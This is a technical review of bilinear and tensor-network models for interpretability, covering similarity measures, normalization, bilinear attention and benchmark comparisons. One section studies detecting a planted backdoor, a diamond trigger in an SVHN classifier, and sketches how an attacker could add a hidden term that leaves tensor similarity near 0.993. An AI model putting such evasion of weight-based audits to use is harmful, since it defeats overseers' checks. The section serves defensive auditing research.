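*When Are Two Networks the Same?* studied this problem in small bilinear networks trained to find the second-highest of four numbers. The numbers came from nine distributions, including skewed, correlated and mostly-zero ones. On eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. On the ninth, where the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The networks learned never to choose that position, which left many of their weights with no effect on the answer.

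The eight good results are encouraging, but four inputs are very few, and on six distributions the networks were right only about half the time or less. (Without biases, a bilinear layer can't distinguish x from −x.) The ninth distribution may be the best guide to language models, where most features rarely occur together and many pair weights have no use. Replacing the Gaussian average with one that reflects real data is possible, but it makes the measure depend on a dataset, and the measure may miss behavior that the dataset doesn't trigger.

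### The backdoor test

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one in an SVHN model, the researchers added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images, labeled those images as 9, and continued training. The diamond then caused the model to predict 9 in 96% of cases, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

To measure how clearly each method separated checkpoints from before and after the backdoor, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

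| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on triggered images gave the clearest signal, but an auditor wouldn't know the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images. The 0.43 figure relies on knowing that the attack targets the digit 9, although an auditor could compute it for all ten digits and look for the one that changed most. Tensor similarity has a modest advantage over raw weights, and the separations are only roughly comparable because each measure has its own typical spread.

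The method found the backdoor by comparing the model with its own earlier checkpoints, which an auditor often won't have. *Watch the Weights* (2025) suggests how much this comparison matters in ordinary language models. It looked for backdoors in five models using the main directions in their weights. Detection was perfect on all five when the original model's weights were subtracted first, but without that step it was perfect on two and no better than chance on another.

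A low similarity also doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless change. In the forgetting experiment, the tensors for the digit 9 barely changed during the control stage, so more training on the same data need not lower the similarity much. But they changed sharply when the model learned the digit 9, which was a legitimate change.

A high similarity doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Suppose a score's interaction matrix has norm 10 and trace 0, and an attacker adds the term (vᵀx)² along a direction v that the score didn't use. The similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.993. If the trigger gives the input a projection of 20 onto v, the extra term adds 400 to the score. The researchers' backdoor came from ordinary training, and nobody tried to hide it from the measure.

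Tensor similarity can flag a change without identifying it. For a one-layer model, an obvious next step would be to decompose the difference between the old and new interaction matrices for the digit 9 and check whether an eigenvector shows the diamond. For ordinary language models, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* translates the main directions of the weight difference into tokens, which can hint at what a backdoor makes the model write. The method covers only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so it misses fine-tuning that changes only the matrices that read from the stream.

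## Attention and normalization

Pearce and colleagues made only the MLPs of their language models bilinear. A transformer with bilinear MLPs normally still has three non-polynomial operations: the softmax that turns attention scores into attention weights, the normalization before each layer, and the softmax that turns the final scores into next-token probabilities.

### What the remaining operations hide

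Softmax exponentiates every attention score and divides each result by their sum. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with a score of 4 lowers the first position's attention weight from 0.88 to 0.12, although its score is still 2. The model's learned weights therefore show how much a pair of features adds to a score, but not how much information the head then moves.

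The final softmax is less of a problem, because the difference between two tokens' scores still shows how strongly an input favors one over the other. Only computing a token's probability requires the scores of all the other tokens. Dooms and colleagues leave this softmax out of the tensor network, and the language model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses it only in the training loss.

Normalization keeps activations at a steady size. RMSNorm, the version in most recent language models, divides the vector x at each position by

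r(x) = √(|x|²/m + ε),

where m is the number of entries and ε is a tiny constant. LayerNorm, an older version, subtracts the average entry first. Both then apply learned scales, which one can fold into the next weight matrix. The division cannot be folded in, because r depends on the input.

Because RMSNorm divides the residual stream by its root mean square, the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix gives only the direction of the earlier layer's influence, not its size. Suppose an early layer writes (3, 0) to an otherwise empty residual stream. RMSNorm turns this into (1.41, 0). If another layer also writes (0, 4), the first entry after normalization falls to 0.85, even though the two contributions are at right angles.

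Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on the correct token's score by holding the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares these estimates with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output in GPT-2 small. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect.

They also examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large output weights but shift all token scores by about the same amount, which softmax cancels, so from the weights alone they appear to do nothing. Yet fixing the neurons at their average values raised the model's loss. The neurons act through the divisor r. They lengthen the final vector, which increases r, shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident.

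### Bilinear attention

A tensor transformer replaces the attention softmax with a product. The simplest option is to square each score. The version in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* is slightly more flexible and multiplies two separately learned scores. If xᵢ is the stream at the position that is attending and xⱼ is the stream at an earlier position, the attention weight is

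Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢᵀM₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀM₂xⱼ),

and the head outputs the sum of AᵢⱼWxⱼ over all j up to i. M₁ and M₂ are each the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and W combines the value and output matrices. The causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions, and rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, do not depend on the content of the text, so the output remains a polynomial.

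The attention output has degree five. Each of the two attention scores contains xᵢ once and xⱼ once, so their product has degree four, and multiplying by Wxⱼ adds one more. Attention can multiply the degree by five and a bilinear MLP can double it, so a transformer with 12 blocks has a nominal degree of 10¹².

Aᵢⱼ depends only on positions i and j, so adding a third position adds one term to the head's output and leaves the existing terms unchanged. Written in terms of features, each term combines two features at position i with three at position j. With a dictionary of 2,048 features, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ combinations for each output direction. Their coefficients factorize, so two tables of 4.2 million entries each, one for M₁ and one for M₂, and a list of 2,048 numbers for W determine them all.

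### Cost at long sequence lengths

Without softmax, one can compute attention without comparing every pair of positions. Let d be the head dimension, the number of entries in each query, key and value. A product of two dot products is itself a dot product of longer vectors:

(q₁ᵀk₁)(q₂ᵀk₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)ᵀ(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ lists all d² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. The head's output at position i is then

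Σⱼ vⱼ(k₁ⱼ ⊗ k₂ⱼ)ᵀ(q₁ᵢ ⊗ q₂ᵢ),

where vⱼ is the value at position j. The part that involves j does not involve the query, so the head can keep a running total of it, a table with d rows and d² columns. Adding a position to the table takes d³ multiplications, and applying the table to a query takes another d³. For n positions the cost is about 2nd³, which is linear in the sequence length and cubic in the head dimension.

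Softmax attention takes about 2n²d multiplications, half for the scores and half for the weighted sum of values. The linear method takes the same number when n = d², which is 16,384 positions for a head dimension of 128. Riggs derives the same condition and correctly evaluates it as 1.6 × 10⁴, but then gives the crossover as 1,600, apparently dropping a zero. At 1,600 positions, the linear method would take about ten times as many multiplications as softmax attention. At a million positions, it would take about 1/61 as many.

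These counts are rough. Softmax attention can skip the half of the pairs that the causal mask blocks, which moves the crossover to about 32,800. The running table also needs memory for about 2.1 million numbers per head, as many as softmax attention stores in the keys and values of 8,192 positions. Softmax attention also has heavily optimized GPU code, so it ran much faster in Riggs's experiments.

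### Rank and sparsity

The longer vectors have d² entries, so the matrix of attention weights has rank at most d² before masking. A softmax pattern over n positions can have rank n. A head needs such a high rank if, for example, many queries must each attend only to a different earlier position. Riggs presents the lower rank as a tradeoff for efficiency, but the limit has no effect until the sequence is longer than d², roughly the length at which the linear method starts to save computation. The two-layer language model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* has a head dimension of 32 and reads 512 tokens at a time, so its rank limit of 1,024 never applies.

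The loss of sharp attention probably matters more. Suppose one position matches a query with a score of 10, and 1,000 others have a score of 1. Softmax gives the match 89% of the weight. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores, so if both have these values, the match gets a weight of 100 and the others get 1 each, which gives the match a share of only 9%. Doubling all the scores raises the softmax share above 99.99%, but it multiplies every bilinear weight by four and leaves the shares unchanged. A bilinear head can isolate the match only by making the other scores close to zero.

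Bilinear attention weights also do not have to add up to 1, and they can be negative. If 50 earlier positions match equally well, a softmax head averages their values, while a bilinear head adds them up. The sum is convenient for counting, but its size depends on the length of the text.

### How RMSNorm changes a polynomial

RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector at a position by one number, 1/r, so the vector keeps its direction. If f is a bilinear layer without biases, then f(x/r) = f(x)/r², so all eigenvector activations are scaled by the same factor and keep their proportions. Normalization also makes it possible to bound the error from dropping eigenvectors with small eigenvalues on every input at once. If the dropped eigenvalues have magnitude at most μ, the error is at most μ|x|². After RMSNorm, |x|² cannot exceed m, so the error is at most μm.

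With biases, the proportions do change, because the layer then has terms of different degree. In (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), the interaction, linear and constant terms are 100, 30 and 2 at x = (10, 10). RMSNorm turns this input into (1, 1), where they are 1, 3 and 2, so the interaction goes from the largest term to the smallest.

Normalization also changes the balance between a layer and the residual stream. The stream after the layer is x + f(x/r), so doubling x doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Without normalization, the layer's output grows faster than x, because doubling x quadruples f(x).

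This contradicts *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, which describes scale invariance as an advantage of tensor networks. According to the post, scaling a direction doesn't change which later components it affects or the ratios between those effects. This is true of a single layer without biases, but not of a layer with a residual connection. For example, if f(x) = x², then f(x) makes up half of the output x + f(x) at x = 1 and 91% of it at x = 10.

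In the comments, a reader hoped that scale invariance would make steering vectors more predictable. These are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. The reader then withdrew the idea, because adding a vector is not the same as scaling one. Adding a times a vector s to the input of a bias-free layer gives

f(x + as) = f(x) + 2a·g(x, s) + a²f(s),

where g is the symmetric two-input form of the layer. The last two terms grow at different rates, so a stronger push also changes the direction of the effect. Riggs replied with a more modest advantage that does hold up: one can calculate from the weights how s interacts with itself and with any other known direction, which a ReLU layer does not allow.

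### Whether RMSNorm is a tensor network

In the same comments, Riggs wrote that RMSNorm "can be treated as a tensor network as well" and mentioned a forthcoming explanation by Dooms. Taken literally, Riggs's claim is false, because a tensor network that receives copies of its input computes a polynomial. A nonconstant polynomial is unbounded, whereas the norm of RMSNorm's output is at most √m.

A weaker version of the claim is true for a stack of bilinear layers without biases. Since r² is a polynomial, one can write

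x + f(x)/r² = (r²x + f(x))/r²,

which is a ratio of two polynomials, each with its own tensor network. The same step works for the next layer. The degree of the numerator can triple with each layer instead of doubling, but at the end all token scores share one positive denominator, so the numerator alone determines their order.

This construction does not work for attention. A term of bilinear attention contains xᵢ twice and xⱼ three times, so normalization divides it by rᵢ²rⱼ³. The odd power of rⱼ leaves a square root, which is not a polynomial (biases in the MLP cause the same problem). Each position also has its own divisor, so putting the sum over positions on a common denominator means multiplying all the divisors together, and the degree would grow with the length of the text. Unless Dooms has a different construction in mind, a transformer with RMSNorm is not a tensor network in any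 sense that would let the algorithms for trees run on it unchanged.

Riggs's models also normalize queries and keys, and Riggs concedes that this part is not a tensor network. The normalization divides each attention score by the lengths of the query and the key, which depend on the entire residual stream at both positions. Riggs sees compositionality as a spectrum and accepts that a small part of the model is not a tensor network, which is reasonable for testing performance. Exact claims about the whole model, such as the tensor similarity between two models, would require removing the normalization.

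### Normalization that folds into the weights

Dividing by a constant avoids all these problems. The χ-nets that Dooms and colleagues trained on house numbers do this once trained, because they divide by a norm averaged over a batch of images, and that average merges into the weights after training. But a fixed divisor doesn't adapt to unusual inputs. In a stack of three bilinear layers without biases, doubling the length of an input makes the output 256 times as large.

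The two-layer language model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* has no normalization inside its layers. Just before the unembedding, it divides every hidden state in the sequence by one number, computed from the hidden state of the first token. This number varies from text to text, but it scales all token scores equally, so their order never changes. Both models are shallow, and it is unclear whether either approach would keep a deep tensor transformer stable during training.

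### Removing normalization after training

Another option is to train with ordinary normalization and then remove it. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning the model for 300 to 800 steps. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) did the same with a GPT-2-sized model whose attention uses sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax that sets many attention weights to exactly zero. This second result comes from a single run, and the extra fine-tuning may have helped.

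Neither study covers gated layers, where removing normalization should be harder. Without normalization, doubling the length of the input vector roughly doubles the output of a ReLU layer but quadruples the output of a bilinear layer.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained small SwiGLU models, which have gated layers, on children's stories and gradually replaced RMSNorm with a fixed scaling during training. The final normalization was the hardest to remove. Once the right token has the highest score, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss, so without the final normalization, training keeps lengthening the final vector. A penalty that held the vector's length near a target mostly prevented this.

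| Study | Parameters | MLP | Increase in loss without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues | 124 million to 1.5 billion | GELU, not gated | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | GPT-2 scale | LeakyReLU, not gated | 0.01 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues | 1 to 30 million | SwiGLU | 0.01 to 0.04 |

A small average increase in loss can hide rare failures. The largest GPT-2 without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, compared with about 2.5 for the original, because it was far too confident on a handful of sequences. Weight-based analysis is supposed to rule out this kind of behavior on unusual inputs. Kanavalau and colleagues avoided the failure by using their own method on the same model, which gave a loss of 2.65.

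There is also some evidence that gating makes models less stable without normalization. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained models with a learned tanh function in place of normalization. Tanh is not a polynomial, so this would not produce a tensor network. Two of six runs with a Llama-style architecture never improved on their starting loss. Replacing SwiGLU with a GELU layer let all three runs converge, while replacing either of two other components left two of three runs failing. Verma suspects that the multiplication in SwiGLU inflates activations and pushes tanh into its flat range. The runs were few and short. Most of Kanavalau and colleagues' runs did not have this problem, perhaps because their models started training with normalization.

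None of these studies removed normalization from a language model with bilinear MLPs. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' image models, where switching to fixed statistics lowered the small convolutional model's ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points. Removing normalization only partly helps interpretability. In Baroni and colleagues' models, the error in estimating a head's direct effect fell from 49% to exactly zero, as the algebra guarantees. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two prompts, did not improve, so other nonlinearities must cause its errors.

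### Reading the rules of a toy language

Riggs has tried to interpret the weights of a tensor transformer trained on an artificial language with known rules. The model has two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs. Some of the language's rules are bigrams, which predict the next word from the current one. For example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a table of scores for each pair of current and next word, in which the bigram statistics are visible. If nothing else contributed to the model's output, the scores for "sees" and "helps" after "alice" would differ by ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25.

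Four other rules, which Riggs calls skip-bigrams, also depend on an earlier word. If "beach" appeared in the last few words and the current word is "big", the next word is "at". Similar rules link "garden" and "old" to "and", "lake" and "new" to "or", and "office" and "small" to "to". In a table of attention weights between words, two of the four rules stand out as positive entries, and the other two are negative. The negative ones still raise the score of the correct next word, because the head multiplies the negative attention weight by a negative entry in its value-output table.

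Looking only for large positive attention weights would therefore miss half the rules. The overall sign of a head's pattern is also arbitrary, since flipping the signs of one query matrix and the value matrix leaves the output unchanged, so one has to read the attention and value-output tables together.

The example is more a sanity check than a discovery. Riggs wrote the rules and knew where to look, and Elhage and colleagues had already read bigrams and similar three-word rules from the weights of ordinary attention-only transformers, despite the softmax. Bilinear attention should have a clearer advantage when the size of an effect matters or when the second layer builds on the first, but the four skip-bigrams require neither.

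## Performance against SwiGLU and other MLP layers

Replacing Swish and softmax with products makes a model easier to analyze but may also make it perform worse. When trained on the same amount of data, language models with bilinear MLPs usually have a loss only about 1% higher than those with SwiGLU, and lower than those with ReLU MLPs. (The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.) Whether 1% counts as equal performance depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

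### What a comparison can hold equal

One way to compare the layers is to match their parameter counts, as Shazeer did by giving the gated layers fewer hidden units than the ReLU MLP. Comparing bilinear layers with SwiGLU layers requires no such adjustment because their matrices have the same shapes.

Matching operation counts gives almost the same result. At a width of 768, each hidden unit needs 2,304 multiplications per token for its weights in L, R and D, but only one evaluation of Swish, so removing Swish barely reduces the operation count.

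Training time can differ more, because it also depends on how often the hardware moves data in and out of memory. A program that applies Swish as a separate step reads and writes all the hidden values an extra time. A fused kernel, a GPU routine that performs several steps in one pass, avoids most of this extra memory traffic.

Which layer performs better can depend on what the comparison holds equal. Suppose a bilinear model needs 6% more text than a SwiGLU model to reach the same loss, but processes text 6% faster. SwiGLU then does better with equal data, but the two tie with equal training time. A developer would care about time if text is plentiful and about data if it is running out. Extra training also happens only once, whereas a model that needs more parameters to catch up uses more compute every time it runs.

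### Shazeer's comparison and its repetition

Shazeer trained models to fill in missing segments of web text, with parameter counts and computation matched across layer types. He trained each type in four short runs of 65,536 steps, to measure the variation between runs, and one full run of 524,288 steps. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, with five short runs and one full run per layer type. They call the bilinear layer "LiGLU". GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ReGLU and GEGLU are gated layers that use ReLU and GELU, respectively, instead of Swish.

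| Layer | Shazeer, short | Shazeer, full | Fedus and colleagues, short | Fedus and colleagues, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | 1.997 | 1.677 | 2.182 | 1.838 |
| GELU MLP | 1.983 | 1.679 | 2.179 | 1.838 |
| GLU | 1.982 | 1.663 | 2.174 | 1.814 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 2.149 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 | 1.645 | 2.145 | 1.803 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 | 2.130 | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 | 2.127 | 1.789 |

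The numbers are losses, which Shazeer calls log-perplexities. In Shazeer's full runs, the corresponding perplexities are 5.35 for ReLU, 5.20 for the bilinear layer and 5.13 for SwiGLU. The bilinear layer achieves 71% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in those runs, and 82% in the repetition. Most of SwiGLU's benefit therefore seems to come from multiplying two linear maps, not from Swish. Shazeer does not explain why the gated layers work and credits "divine benevolence".

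SwiGLU's lead over the bilinear layer is small but probably real. In the short runs by Fedus and colleagues, the gap in loss was 0.022, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.005. Smaller gaps are less reliable. For example, ReGLU had a slightly lower loss than the bilinear layer in Shazeer's full run but a slightly higher one in the full run by Fedus and colleagues.

The repetition was not independent, because Shazeer was one of its authors and it used the same codebase. Fedus and colleagues found that most of the transformer modifications that helped either were minor changes or had originated in that codebase. The models in both studies had 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers of width 768 and 223 million parameters, nearly twice the figure Sharkey gave in the 2023 note.

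Results on downstream tasks were less consistent. After fine-tuning, Shazeer's bilinear model scored 83.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the same as the ReLU model and 0.6 points below SwiGLU. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it answered 83.8% of questions exactly correctly, more than any other model (SwiGLU answered 83.4%). Differences of this size are close to the variation between runs. When Fedus and colleagues trained models to translate English into German, the bilinear model scored 26.5, ReLU 26.6 and SwiGLU 27.0.

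### Small language models and image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues compared gated layers in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories.

| What the comparison holds equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer epochs to reach the bilinear model's loss. This advantage disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, so each SwiGLU epoch must have taken about 6% longer. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data are abundant. They say the results held at all the sizes they tried, but they give figures for only one.

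The tie at equal time probably won't last in larger models. Since the two layers do almost the same arithmetic, the time difference must come mainly from the implementation, and Pearce and colleagues note that fused kernels could change the result. Measurements in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* suggest that the bilinear layer's speed advantage also shrinks with width. A training step through a single SwiGLU layer took 14% longer than through a bilinear one at the smallest setting (width 256), but only about 2% longer at width 2,048. Fedus and colleagues' bilinear model was likewise less than 2% faster than their SwiGLU model, measured in steps per second. A 2% speedup would not make up for the bilinear model needing 6% more data.

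The deficit is larger in the image classifiers that Dooms and colleagues trained on SVHN, the dataset of house-number digits.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that χ-nets retain "equal accuracy" is inconsistent with this table. The three-layer χ-net was less accurate than the one-layer ReLU network, and the four-layer χ-net made about an eighth more errors than its ReLU counterpart. The appendix's phrase "near-accuracy parity" is fairer. Polynomial networks can do better than this on images, as the ImageNet models of Wang and colleagues show, but those models also have redesigned convolution and attention modules.

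### Models with 500 million parameters

The largest models trained from scratch with bilinear layers seem to be those in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They cover every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs counted how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

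Swapping SwiGLU for bilinear MLPs made almost no difference. Bilinear attention performed slightly worse, and the tensor transformer, which uses both replacements, needed about 4% more batches than the standard model. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. This range is a personal judgment about the caveats, not a statistical interval.

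The models with bilinear attention were about 10% larger, because each head has two query matrices and two key matrices. At the size of one model Riggs published (18 layers of width 1,152), the extra matrices add about 48 million weights, which agrees with the 10%. Extra weights normally help, so the data penalty at equal size is probably more than 4%.

To make the comparison fairer, Riggs added differential attention, which also uses two sets of queries and keys and which its inventors reported to be much more efficient than standard attention. In Riggs's runs it did about 100% worse, which Riggs suggests could be due to the scale, the training settings or a bug. Because this baseline failed, the effect of the extra parameters remains unmeasured.

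The 4% also does not measure differences in training time, because Riggs treated all models as equally fast per step to adjust for softmax attention's faster GPU code.

The most serious caveat is that tuning may have affected the comparison. Riggs had first trained models about the size of GPT-2 small, and the tensor variants did much worse at that size. Riggs suspects this was because other people had optimized the codebase's settings and architecture for a GPT-2-sized model with softmax attention, rather than because the tensor variants improve with scale. At 500 million parameters, the settings suit neither design especially well, which may make the comparison more even. Separating the effect of size from that of tuning would take a search over training settings at several sizes. Riggs, whose experiments cost about $500 in total, did not run one.

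Later work has relied heavily on these runs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* states that tensor transformers, which have both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention, perform comparably to standard transformers on language. It cites four works for this, but only Riggs's post tested such a model. The others are Sharkey's theoretical note, the paper by Pearce and colleagues, whose language models have softmax attention, and the χ-net paper, whose models classify images. The evidence for bilinear MLPs is considerably better than the evidence for tensor transformers.

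### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Jason Abohwo and Thomas Mosen tried to remove the performance gap without losing the readable weights. Their layer, described in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, computes D((Lx) ⊙ σ(Rx)), where σ is a function they call Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS):

σ(z) = (z − c·sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|).

They set c to 0.01 and λ to 0.5. Setting both to zero gives σ(z) = z, which makes the layer bilinear. With their settings, σ(z) is 0.086 at z = 0.1, 0.66 at z = 1 and 1.67 at z = 10, and it never exceeds 2. The layer therefore behaves almost like a bilinear one for small inputs, but for large ones its output grows only in proportion to the input.

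Abohwo and Mosen argue that quadratic functions train badly because their gradients vanish for small inputs and explode for large ones. This can't fully explain the gap, because Swish(z) approaches z for large positive z, so SwiGLU also grows quadratically in that range.

The comparison covers five gated layers in two-layer image classifiers, with results averaged over five runs, and in a small four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories. The table gives the results at the end of training.

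| Function in the gate | MNIST loss | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.143 | 97.8% | 0.567 | 84.6% | 7.80 |
| ReLU | 0.131 | 97.7% | 0.532 | 84.2% | 7.65 |
| GELU | 0.068 | 97.9% | 0.360 | 86.8% | 7.80 |
| Swish | 0.073 | 97.8% | 0.361 | 86.8% | 7.73 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 97.9% | 0.389 | 86.2% | 7.63 |

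On both image datasets, SQS closed about 85% of the gap in loss between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU. On MNIST, the bilinear network was exactly as accurate as the SwiGLU network but had nearly twice the loss, so it must have given the correct digit a much lower probability on some images.

The language results are too close to rank the layers. All five losses fall between 1.902 and 1.907, apparently from one run each, and the models were too small to write coherent stories. On the image tasks, the paper's text says at one point that SQS reached the lowest final loss, but the table gives lower losses for GELU and Swish on both datasets.

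Abohwo and Mosen compute eigenvectors from the SQS network's weights as if σ were absent. The eigenvectors look like digits and clothes, and the most important ones have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But they did not make the same comparison for SwiGLU, so it is unclear whether SQS preserves the eigenvectors any better than an ordinary gate would.

More fundamentally, an SQS layer is not a polynomial, so its eigenvector activations do not add up to its output. σ shrinks the hidden units' products by amounts that differ between units and inputs. At z = 3, for instance, it shrinks a product to 40% of its bilinear value. An SQS layer may keep the eigenvector pictures, but it lacks the exact decomposition that distinguishes bilinear layers from other gated layers.

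### Above a billion parameters

Nobody seems to have published a comparison above a billion parameters that includes a bilinear layer trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues removed the gate from a 1.1-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning, which raised the loss by about 0.05, but this tests converting an existing model rather than training a bilinear one from scratch. Riggs leaves scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, to future work.

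Researchers have tested other alternatives to SwiGLU at this scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with an MLP that squares the output of ReLU, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had a lower training loss, and the gap grew with model size, reaching 1%. The paper estimates that this improvement could speed up pretraining by 20–25%, while SwiGLU was at most 5% slower to run.

Bilinear layers had a loss 0.5% higher than SwiGLU in Fedus and colleagues' full run, 0.7% higher in Shazeer's and 1.2% higher on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues' small model could make up a 1.2% gap with about 6% more training. At the exchange rate in *Training nGPT*, the same three gaps would correspond to roughly 10% to 30% of pretraining. This calculation is rough, since the models and datasets differ and the gap itself may change with scale, but it is reason enough not to apply the 6% figure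 to a large model.

The gap could change in either direction with model size. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), an alternative gate called MemGLU beat SwiGLU in all three pairs of runs at 9 million parameters and lost all three at 30 million, by about 0.1% each time. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) found the reverse for a layer called ParGLU, which was slightly worse than SwiGLU at 30 million parameters but had about 2% lower perplexity at 75 and 152 million. ParGLU also beat SwiGLU every time in a separate set of 11 models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Neither paper reports results for a bilinear layer, but both show that a ranking from 30 million parameters may not hold even at slightly different sizes.

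### Few data and many epochs

Dooms and colleagues report that bilinear layers may do worse when the dataset is fixed. If a bilinear model needs 6% more data, a developer with plenty of text can train on more of it, but one with a fixed dataset can only repeat the data. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks benefit from more epochs while χ-nets sometimes do not, though they give no measurements for this.

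Abohwo and Mosen's results allow a partial check, because they recorded losses throughout 20 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The bilinear network did fall behind the ReLU-gated one. On MNIST, its loss was slightly lower a quarter of the way through training (0.264 against 0.270) but higher at the end (0.143 against 0.131). On Fashion-MNIST, its deficit grew from 0.019 to 0.035. Its deficit against SwiGLU, however, shrank on both datasets, and it was still improving at the end of training. Abohwo and Mosen trained these networks with noisy images, which reduces overfitting, so a weakness caused by overfitting might not appear in their results.

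Overfitting is a plausible cause of this weakness, since adding noise to the inputs reduced overfitting in bilinear MNIST models and better regularization helped polynomial image networks. If so, the right training recipe could remove much of the weakness.

The question also matters for large language models, because some train on repeated text. *Training nGPT* reports that its 30-billion-parameter model was trained on most of its tokens at least twice, and that repeated tokens improved the model less than new ones. The comparisons of bilinear layers in language models do not vary how often the text repeats, so the size of any extra penalty is unknown.

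## How networks with quadratic activations learn

Most theory about training quadratic networks concerns a close relative of the bilinear layer: a network with one output whose hidden units each square a single linear function of the input. It computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢᵀx)² = xᵀQx, with Q = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ,

where wᵢ holds the input weights of hidden unit i and aᵢ is its output weight. The theorems below keep the aᵢ fixed and train only the wᵢ.

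Like x₁x₂, any bilinear unit is a difference of two squares:

(lᵀx)(rᵀx) = ½(pᵀx)² − ½(qᵀx)², where p = (l + r)/√2 and q = (l − r)/√2.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) uses this identity to build logic gates out of squared units. Going from l and r to p and q only rotates the weights, so plain gradient descent follows the same path in either description. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight separately, so its path changes. A bilinear layer with one output, k hidden units and fixed nonzero output weights is therefore a network of 2k squared units, k with positive output weights and k with negative ones. Any theorem about networks of squared units applies to it if the theorem allows output weights of both signs.

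### Learning as matrix recovery

Each prediction xᵀQx is linear in the entries of Q, so the squared loss is a convex quadratic function of those entries. Every local minimum is therefore a global one.

The loss is not convex in the weights. With one input, one hidden unit and the target x², the loss is proportional to (w² − 1)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a local maximum at w = 0. The same loss written in terms of Q = w² is (Q − 1)², which has a single minimum.

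Each training example gives one linear equation for the entries of Q. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) therefore treats training as matrix sensing, which means recovering an unknown matrix from linear measurements, with xxᵀ as the measurement. Recovery can succeed with fewer measurements than the matrix has entries if the matrix has low rank and the method favors low-rank answers, as it does with weight decay.

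### Weight decay as a penalty on eigenvalues

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For one bilinear unit with an output weight of 1 or −1, half that sum satisfies

½(|l|² + |r|²) ≥ |l||r|,

with equality when l and r have the same length. The unit can always reach equality without changing its function, by lengthening one vector and shortening the other. The eigenvalues of the unit's interaction matrix are ½(lᵀr ± |l||r|), up to sign, so their absolute values add up to exactly |l||r|.

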